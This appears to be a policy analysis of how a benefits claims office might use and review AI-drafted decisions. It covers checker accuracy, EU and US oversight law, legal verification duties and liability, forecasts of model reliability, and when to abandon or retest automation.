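That missing number could decide whether the claims office should use AI checkers. The office could send out every draft that passes all the checkers and have staff redo the rest by hand. If the checkers catch 93% of errors and together flag 10% of correct drafts, staff redo about 1,660 decisions a month. Staff then spend an average of two minutes per claim, and 0.7% of decisions are wrong. But if each of 11 checkers independently flags 10% of correct drafts, together they flag 69%, and the average rises to 8.5 minutes, slightly more than full review takes. With the best single system, 232 errors would pass the check,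 so the office could not send out the unflagged drafts unread.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning and tested 12 systems on them. The best caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, and most systems had false-positive rates below 10%.

Tools helped when they gave the checker information or abilities the model lacked. In astrophysics, a system that had to retrieve the cited papers caught 47% of citation errors, while no other system caught more than 27%. A system that could write and run code caught 91% of numerical errors. A checker at the claims office should likewise be able to open the case file and recalculate the payment, instead of only rereading the draft.

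AI checkers are weakest at noticing what is missing. Fox and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of clinical notes, one complete and one with a single flaw. The judges scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when something had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when something had been left out, where chance is 50%. Rewording the instructions and taking votes did not solve the problem.

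The AI did better when it worked from a checklist, first listing the facts established in the consultation and then looking for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 25% of the notes that had omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both versions missed most of the notes with omissions, so a person still has to check for them. If the claims office uses an AI checker first, its reviewers should start from the case file and ask which facts the draft leaves out.

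## When do law and professional duty decide the matter?

The arrangement that took the claims office the least staff time, 800 hours a month, was to send out high-confidence drafts unread and have staff write the other decisions. If the office decides claims for public benefits in the European Union, sending drafts unread may be illegal, however accurate they are. Some rules require a person to be involved, some require that person's review to be effective, and some require the organisation to stop using the system.

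### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest duties for high-risk systems. These include stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A tool that helps an authority decide who qualifies for benefits falls in the last group. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and national enforcement bodies. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

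The provider, usually the system's developer, has to deal with the risks first. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall, so a low average cannot excuse one serious hazard. The article sets no error rate, so someone still has to choose a tolerance. VDE, a German engineering association, explains that the provider may not put the system on the market if the remaining risk is not acceptable.

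Providers must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse any output, and halt the system. Oversight only has to match the risk and context, so the article does not require a person to read every output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

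The claims office would be a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system. Deployers must assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, and suspend its use in case of risk, according to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024). Under the Act, "risk" means a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Error rates above the office's own tolerance would not by themselves trigger the duty to suspend use, but a pattern of wrongful refusals could. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a public authority also may not use a high-risk system that the provider has failed to register.

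It is still unclear how regulators will test whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether overseers do their job. An office whose reviewers catch a third of the errors could pass a checklist but would probably fail an experiment.

### Decisions without a person

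Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

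Decisions on benefit claims have legal effects, so the office would need an exception to send out any of them unread. Adding a clerk who clicks "approve" would not change this, because British guidance quoted in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) says Article 22 still applies to a decision that a person has merely "rubber-stamped". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, ruling in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The UK loosened its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but the test there is still whether a person was meaningfully involved.

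When the model is fairly good, constant agreement with it is a poor test of whether human involvement is real, though some guidance treats such agreement as a sign that it is not. If the claims office's reviewers meet the tolerance, they reject 7% of drafts and accept 93%. If the model's error rate fell to 2%, they would need to reject only 1%. Careful and careless reviewers would then have almost identical records, and the office would need to plant errors in the drafts to tell them apart.

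### US federal rules and the NIST framework

The main rules for US federal agencies are in M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained operators, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency that cannot follow these practices must safely stop using the AI unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver. The memorandum does not bind private companies or state governments.

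NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. Under its Manage 1.1 section, organisations should determine whether a system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. Under Manage 2.4, they should decide in advance who can override, disengage or deactivate a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use. If severe harm is occurring, the framework also advises stopping safely until the organisation can manage the risk.

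| Rule | Does it demand review? | Must the review be effective? | Must use stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | No | Not addressed | The provider cannot sell a system with unacceptable risk |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Oversight, but rarely of each output | Yes | Overseers must have the power to stop it |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competent people must oversee use | Through training, authority and support | Yes, if use presents a risk to health, safety or rights |
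| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, for significant decisions without an exception | Guidance says it must be meaningful | Only the solely automated decisions |
| M-25-21 | Oversight suited to the use | Operators must be trained and the system monitored | Yes, without the minimum practices or a waiver |
| NIST framework | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended when risk is unacceptable |

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

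Green surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by algorithms, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for meaningful human input. Green argues that none of these approaches offers reliable protection, because people cannot do the oversight the policies require. They follow bad algorithmic advice and often override good advice, and training and explanations have not solved the problem.

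Green's second objection is that these policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency that promises human review can adopt a tool it would otherwise have to improve or reject, then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

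Green would make agencies justify a system before they adopt it, with evidence that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve it. If an agency can't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides and can't improve it enough, Green thinks the agency should stop using it.

The main reply is that review has purposes besides catching errors. A person who signs a decision can explain it and answer for it, and someone who has lost a benefit can ask another person to reconsider. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Vos (2026), the senior judge for civil justice in England and Wales, makes a version of this argument for courts. Vos expects machines to become at least as reliable as human judges, but argues that even then courts should not impose machine-made decisions on people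 who have not consented.

This is a good reason to keep a person responsible, but it doesn't show that a quick look at each draft is enough to do so. A reviewer with 90 drafts a day and no say over the model has little control. Vos also worries that AI will advise judges faster than they can check the advice, which would blur the line between machine-assisted and machine-made decisions. Green points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to use a right of appeal, and that the harm may already have happened by the time they appeal.

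Green's evidence is strongest for predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, because a reviewer cannot look up the answer. It also predates today's language models. A claims reviewer can check a date against the file, so review is more likely to work for claims. But Green's demand for evidence before adoption still seems right. The office can meet it by measuring the catch rate before adopting review. It can protect accountability separately by giving appeals to someone who decides the claim from scratch, without seeing the draft.

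### Lawyers and the verification-value paradox

Courts and professional bodies have applied existing duties to lawyers' use of AI. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York federal court sanctioned lawyers who had filed citations that a chatbot invented. The court relied partly on Rule 11, which requires lawyers to make reasonable inquiries before they sign a filing. In 2024, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 applied the duties of competence, confidentiality, communication and candour to generative AI, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts. Judicial guidance in England and Wales tells judges to check the accuracy of any information from an AI tool before relying on it.

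The legal scholar Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that these duties often cancel the benefit of AI. Austin (2026), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, summarises the argument as a formula:

net value of AI = efficiency gains − verification costs

A lawyer must not mislead the court, so the need to check AI output stays high. *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (Yuvaraj, 2025) adds that trust in AI makes mistakes more damaging and checking more important. Any gain in efficiency would therefore be offset by more checking, leaving AI with negligible value for much research, drafting and document review. Yuvaraj cites a study in which AI tools built for law firms gave false information 17% to 33% of the time.

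Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives the example of a model that does ten hours of research and returns 25 citations. The lawyer has to check that each case exists and supports the point, which by the article's estimate could take eight hours or more. Eight hours is about 19 minutes per citation. At ten minutes each, the checks would take a little over four hours. The argument therefore depends on the checking time, which nobody in this debate has measured.

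A practising lawyer makes this objection in Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*. Lawyers already verify memos from junior colleagues and summaries of evidence, so checking is part of the job with or without AI. The article also argues that people make mistakes, that general chatbots are the wrong tools for legal research, and that a lawyer can use AI for some parts of a file and not others. But the trials of police reports and patient messages give little support to its claim that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one. A reader replied that an invented case creates extra work, because a lawyer can search for a long time before concluding that it does not exist.

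The strongest argument is that value varies by task. Law Journal Newsletters makes the same distinction, with light verification for low-stakes tasks and heavy verification for core legal work. Vos wants a person to check everything AI produces for legal use, but says it still saves hours on case summaries, translations and chronologies. The result may be different for public defenders, who represent people who cannot afford a lawyer. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) considers the failure rates of AI-generated research unacceptable in practice, because a wrong precedent can affect the outcome of a case.

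Yuvaraj's formula also leaves out any gain in accuracy over manual work. In the earlier example where each escaped error counted as 5,000 lost minutes, the best review took longer than writing the decision by hand, so the formula would give the model a negative value. But if reviewers could catch 99% of the errors, the review was still worth the extra time because it left far fewer wrong decisions than manual work did.

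### What happens when lawyers don't check?

The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *GenAI Fake Law and Fallout Report* (2025) collected 520 cases from ten countries and territories between January 2023 and September 2025 in which official records noted suspected or confirmed use of generative AI. The cases include proper use as well as misuse, so the total is not a count of sanctions. We also can't calculate an error rate from them, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem.

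The penalties vary widely. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, who had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors, was not fined. In New York, a federal judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

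*Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (Human Resources Director, July 2026) reports that a court sanctioned a lawyer and referred the lawyer for possible discipline, although it only suspected that AI was used. Vos likewise thinks lawyers deserve sanctions for false material under their name, whether it came from a trainee, an assistant or a model.

These cases are weak evidence for the paradox. Checking that a cited case exists is one of the easier checks in legal work, and the sanctioned lawyers evidently did not do it properly. Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes more work, and a mistake there is less likely to make the news.

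### Who is liable for an escaped error?

The organisation that uses a model will often be liable for its errors, even if another company built it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

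Professional advisers face a similar risk. Yuvaraj expects negligence claims over AI-generated advice and cites Deloitte's partial refund to the Australian government for a report with errors allegedly made by AI. Users can no longer easily claim that such errors were unexpected. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that false output is a foreseeable engineering risk rather than a random glitch, and that this changes the analysis of professional responsibility and liability.

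An office that has audited its model has even less excuse. If its records show that 2% of reviewed decisions are wrong and that it tolerates only 1%, a claimant's lawyer could use them to argue that the office knew about the problem. The office therefore has reason to act on its audits. Avoiding audits would not protect it, since an office that never measured a foreseeable risk is also in a poor position. Review records matter too because, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, how closely overseers followed their instructions will count under the AI Act if a system causes harm.

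The developer may share the liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so it would not help a claimant whose only loss was a month's benefits.

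### When compulsory review costs more than manual work

A duty to review AI output usually applies only if the organisation uses AI, so the organisation can go back to manual work if reviewing and repairing the output takes longer. At the claims office's present error rate, repairs take 0.84 minutes per decision, so manual work is faster once the law requires more than about 11 minutes of review per decision. Review could easily take that long if a rule required reviewers to decide every claim independently before opening the draft.

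The office should not reduce the review to a glance in order to justify automation. That would save time only by skipping what the law requires, and the office would still be liable for the errors.

A legal duty can also require checks that, on average, take more time than the harm they prevent is worth. Suppose the office had to give each of its 6,000 confident drafts a 2.5-minute review. This would take 250 hours a month and catch about 27 of the 54 errors. Each error caught would take more than nine hours of reading, while the office values the harm from an error at a little over six hours. The office would still have to do the reviews unless a law authorised automated decisions. This split would take about 1,055 hours a month, still less than full review or manual work, provided that regulators accepted such a short review as meaningful.

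An organisation has two good reasons to keep review that takes longer than manual work. One is that the reviewed drafts contain fewer errors than drafts people write alone, and the difference is worth the extra time. The other is that the organisation has too few people who can write the decisions but enough who can check them. A benefits office, for example, cannot stop deciding claims, and a long backlog harms claimants too.

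Otherwise, the organisation should look for a smaller task for the model. A law firm could use it to build a chronology in which every entry links to a document, and have lawyers do the research themselves. The claims office could have staff write the decisions and then use AI to check them for errors. This would keep a person in charge of each decision but save no staff time.

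## How long should one wait for a better model?

An organisation that returns a task to people because the model makes too many errors is betting that no better model will arrive soon. Saying that AI will never be good enough at the task is a forecast, and even specialists find such forecasts difficult. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best models would complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person 24 hours. At the time, the best model managed about five hours. By March the estimate for a newer model was about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They used a new, harder set of tasks,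 so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the January forecast may have been about right.

An office deciding how long to wait has to judge whether errors on its own task will fall far enough, and soon enough, to justify what it pays in the meantime, which it can do without predicting the progress of AI in general.

### How fast are models improving?

Cotra's figures are time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. METR (2026) found that this horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

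The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

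METR's tasks mostly involve software, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while office work is often vaguer. METR found that models score substantially lower when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. In the November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

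Epoch AI tested models on its own regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research, by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A reviewer would have had to examine the experiment's set-up to notice the mistake.

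In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%. If the October and November scores are comparable, one company's upgrade made a large difference to this work and the other's made almost none.

General rankings would not have shown this, since the two newer models score about the same on Epoch's overall index. Their predecessors, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, also had uneven strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

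### Does reliability improve as fast as ability?

A model that succeeds half the time is no use to an office that tolerates 1% errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an analysis that found the horizon for 80% success is roughly a quarter of the horizon for 50%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects a similar trend at higher reliability, but this is an extrapolation.

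If a model is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of human work that a task contains, its 99% horizon is about one seventieth of its 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes.

Agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, can also succeed at a task once and fail when they repeat it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds from the chance that all of them do. If a model succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, three attempts have a 99.9% chance of producing at least one success but only a 73% chance of producing three. The first figure is closer to what a demonstration shows, and the second is closer to what an office gets when it relies on every output. Overall reliability improved only slightly over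 24 months of model development, with moderate gains on one of the paper's two benchmarks and tiny gains on the other.

*ResearchGym* (2026) found a similar gap in AI research tasks. Its agent sometimes did very well, but it beat the best existing method in only one of 15 complete runs and finished about a quarter of the subtasks on average. Both studies date from February 2026, so neither tested the current models.

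Some failures are consistent, which makes them more useful to an office than random ones. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The claims office could run a new model several times on the same sample of claims and give staff the types of claim that the model always gets wrong.

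Agents' measured success rates on real work inside AI companies have risen, but from a low level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed tasks that the company's researchers delegated to them, without anyone stepping in. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks changed over the period, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out, so researchers may simply have become better at choosing what to delegate.

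In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what models do reliably at work. Naam's ratios imply that the 80% horizon for delegated work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, compared with almost 27 hours when extrapolated from benchmarks. The size of this gap is debatable, and Naam acknowledges the objection that some delegated tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth were, no model could reach 80% at any length. But Epoch's results also suggest that benchmark scores considerably overstate how dependably models work.

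### From a trend to a date

If a model has a constant chance of error per minute, doubling its horizon roughly halves its error rate on short tasks. The claims office can use this to estimate roughly when errors will fall within tolerance. Errors would halve every 3.6 months at METR's latest doubling time, or every seven months on the older trend. OpenAI's agents failed at 77% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 54% in October. At that pace, errors would halve about every 14 months.

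| Errors halve every | Months to fall from 20% to 8% | Months to fall from 8% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 5 | 11 |
| 7 months | 9 | 21 |
| 14 months | 18 | 41 |

A model that gets 8% of claims wrong could therefore reach 1% in less than a year, or take well over three years. Even this range may be too narrow. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that task length hardly affects difficulty for AI between two and 30 minutes. A claim decision takes 12 minutes, so its length is little help in predicting how soon a model will master it. Some errors may not become less frequent at all, such as those caused by a fact missing from the file or by a rule nobody has written down.

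Progress on one task may also come in jumps. A model that meets 65% of an employer's requirements and one that meets 90% can both fail every task, and the next release might then pass several. The office will learn more by testing each release than by extrapolating from past scores.

### What does paying for review buy?

The claims office has no reason to wait while its model gets 8% of drafts wrong, because full review already takes less time than manual work. Whether to wait becomes a question if the error rate is above break-even, say 20%. Review and repair then take 13.1 minutes per decision, against 12 by hand, so the office loses about 180 hours a month. It also issues 20 more wrong decisions a month than staff would by hand. Counting the harm from each as 373 minutes raises the monthly loss to about 305 hours.

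The office could instead return to manual work and test new models as they appear. This would avoid the monthly loss and keep the option of automating later. Continued review is worth paying for only if it provides something this alternative does not.

The reason most often given for keeping live review while waiting for a better model is that it produces training data. At a 20% error rate, reviewers would correct about 1,900 drafts a month, which the office could use to improve the prompt or train a model. But manual work also produces 10,000 correct or nearly correct decisions a month, each with its case file. The office can run the model in the background on some of the same claims, without using its drafts, and collect its mistakes without reviewing everything. Live review adds much more when manual work leaves no record of the right answer, or when the model's own actions change what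 happens next, as in driving.

**A smoother switch** can be worth more. If the office disbands its review team, it may need time to train a new one and set up the software again. Suppose this takes two months, and a new release arrives that gets only 8% of drafts wrong. Fully reviewing that model's drafts would save about 485 hours a month compared with manual work, counting the harm from errors, so the office would lose about 970 hours of savings during the delay.

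The office can compare this with its monthly loss of 305 hours. Keeping the review team is worthwhile only if the better model arrives within a little over three months. If the chance of that is one in two, the office should be willing to wait about half as long. At METR's fastest rate, errors would take about five months to fall from 20% to 8%, so with these numbers the office should go back to manual work. Smaller improvements before then would reduce the loss and could justify a longer wait. Keeping the software and instructions ready would make restarting quicker, which would justify a shorter wait.

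An office that keeps review because it has too few people to write the decisions should hire or train staff while it waits.

### What does a retest cost?

Suppose an auditor needs 12 minutes to check a draft thoroughly, the same time it takes to write one. Auditing 300 drafts from a new model takes 60 hours. Reading all 10,000 drafts from the 20% model takes about 1,800 hours every month, not counting repairs. The office could test a new model every month and still spend far less time on testing than it loses by continuing the review.

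Review becomes worthwhile again once the new model's error rate is clearly below break-even, even if it is still above the 1% tolerance. The break-even rate is about 14.5% when the office counts the harm from errors. If the office tests a model on 300 drafts and accepts it with at most 32 errors, a model exactly at break-even passes about 3% of the time and one with an 8% error rate passes about 96% of the time. The office would need something like 299 drafts without an error only if it planned to use the drafts unread.

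Bad models take less time to test, because auditors can stop at the 33rd error. If a model's error rate is 20%, they would reach that point after about 165 drafts, or 33 hours. They can save more time by testing the model on claims that staff have just decided by hand, since someone has already read the file and found the answer. Staff make errors too, so an auditor should settle any disagreement between the staff and the model.

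The office should test each new model on fresh claims, as it would a new prompt, using a prompt that suits the model. It should also time some reviews, since longer drafts could cancel the gain from fewer errors.

### When should the office stop?

An office that keeps paying for review in the hope of a better model should write down beforehand what would end the wait. These rules suit the example with a 20% error rate.

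| Rule | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Three months from today | Staff take the task back unless a model has passed the test |
| Budget | 540 hours of staff time beyond the cost of manual work | Staff take the task back, even before the deadline |
| Error target | At most 32 errors in 300 fresh drafts, with no breach of the limit on wrongful refusals | The office keeps full review and stops counting it as a temporary loss |
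| Retest trigger | A new release that does better than the old model on 100 past claims | The office audits 300 new drafts |

The deadline and the budget serve different purposes. If drafts became longer or claims harder, the office could use up the budget in six weeks. A deadline also matters when the monthly loss is small, because a small loss can continue for years without anyone noticing. The police in Anchorage had a natural deadline, the end of their three-month trial of AI-written reports.

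If the office returns to manual work, it should still retest models but change what triggers a retest. It could test at least twice a year, even if no release looks promising, and also when the price falls or a rule change makes claims simpler. For models already in use, an update or a rise in audited errors should reopen the decision.

Preferably, someone other than the person who proposed the project should decide whether the office has met its rules. The office should extend the deadline only if it has new evidence from the task, such as an audited fall in errors from 20% to 15%. A supplier's promise of a better model next quarter is not enough, because the office can stop paying for review and still test that model when it arrives.

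### How do sunk costs distort the decision?

A sunk cost is money or effort that nobody can recover. If the office has spent 2,000 hours on prompts and training, those hours are gone whether it continues or stops. Only future costs and benefits should affect the choice.

People often find it hard to disregard what they have already spent. In an experiment in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer sold theatre season tickets at full price or at a randomly assigned discount. People who had paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season, although all the tickets covered the same performances. A manager who has spent a year on an AI project has more at stake than a theatregoer, including a reputation for good judgement.

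The mistake can sound like caution. A manager may say that stopping now would waste the investment, or that the model is almost good enough. The second claim might be true, and an audit can test it. It helps to ask whether the office would start the project today, given the current error rate and the software it already owns. The software counts in that decision because it still has value, but the hours spent building it don't.

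Conversely, managers who have publicly abandoned an AI tool may be reluctant to test its successor, because a good result would make the first attempt look badly timed. Deciding in advance what will trigger a retest also protects against this reluctance.

### What happened at Amazon, Ford and Waymo?

Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and sensors to work out what shoppers take, so they can leave without stopping at a till. The technology news site The Information reported in 2024 that about 700 of every 1,000 sales needed human review in 2022, against an internal target of 20 to 50. To reach the target, Amazon would have had to cut the review rate by a factor of 14 to 35.

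Amazon disputed this account of the reviewers' number and role. It said they mainly labeled data to improve the system and checked only the small minority of shopping visits where the system could not determine the purchases with confidence. Even if the reported figure is right, it is not an error rate, because reviewers may check sales that the system would have recorded correctly.

In April 2024, Amazon said it was replacing Just Walk Out with smart trolleys in its US Fresh supermarkets because shoppers wanted to see their receipts and savings as they shopped. It kept the system in its smaller Go shops at the time and continued to sell it to other businesses, such as shops in stadiums and airports, so the decision does not show that the cost of review ended the project. The decision suggests that a technology can suit small shops better than supermarkets, and that waiting for better accuracy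 would not have given supermarket shoppers a running receipt.

Part of the job of Ford's 350 veteran engineers was to repair AI tools, and the company still uses AI for inspection, so this was not simply another retreat from automation. Ford's case supports bringing in people who know the work to repair an automated process, but it provides little evidence about whether manual inspection would have been cheaper. Timing also matters, because an organisation that loses its experienced staff may need years to replace them.

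Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, is the best-known example of persistence that led to automation. For years, its cars carried safety drivers who could take over. In 2020 the company opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area. Supervised driving had given it data and safety evidence that it could not have collected by keeping the cars off the road and testing new software once a quarter. Waymo also had a parent company that could fund more than a decade of losses, and reaching driverless operation does not prove that it has recovered the investment.

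Epoch's experience is closer to that of an ordinary office. In February 2026, one of its researchers tried to automate his work, and the AI failed every task he gave it. Epoch found, without having to review thousands of bad charts, that by October Claude Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt. It therefore removed this task from its test and now partly automates it.

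### How can an office keep manual work possible?

A plan to return to manual work is useful only if the office can carry it out, which becomes harder if AI has let the office cut staff. At a model error rate of 8%, full review needs about nine full-time people and manual work about 13. If the office cut its staff to nine and then lost the model, those nine could write only about 7,000 decisions a month, and the backlog would grow by about 3,000 claims a month until the office found more people.

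If the office sent high-confidence drafts out unread, it would need only 800 hours of work a month, and the same failure would leave 6,000 claims undecided each month. The office can keep spare staff, train people in other departments to help for a few weeks, or arrange temporary cover. It should subtract the cost of this from the model's savings.

**Practice** guards against the loss of skill discussed earlier, although the evidence for this loss is mixed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But a language model can write the whole decision, whereas a calculator only does the arithmetic. The decisions reviewers write by hand for practice should include difficult claims, and someone should check the results.

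Records should let a new clerk do the job without the model. They include current rules, templates, and difficult past decisions with the reasons for them. The office should also keep access to any older software the work needs. If a rule appears only in the prompt, the office may lose it when it changes supplier. Keeping past claims with settled answers makes it quicker to train staff and test new models.

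The office could test all this by turning the model off for one day each quarter. It receives about 480 claims on a normal day, and nine reviewers could decide about 340 of them by hand. The remaining 140 or so would take roughly 29 extra hours of work to clear. The office would also learn how long it now takes to decide claims by hand, how often those decisions are wrong, and whether anyone still knows how to use the old forms.
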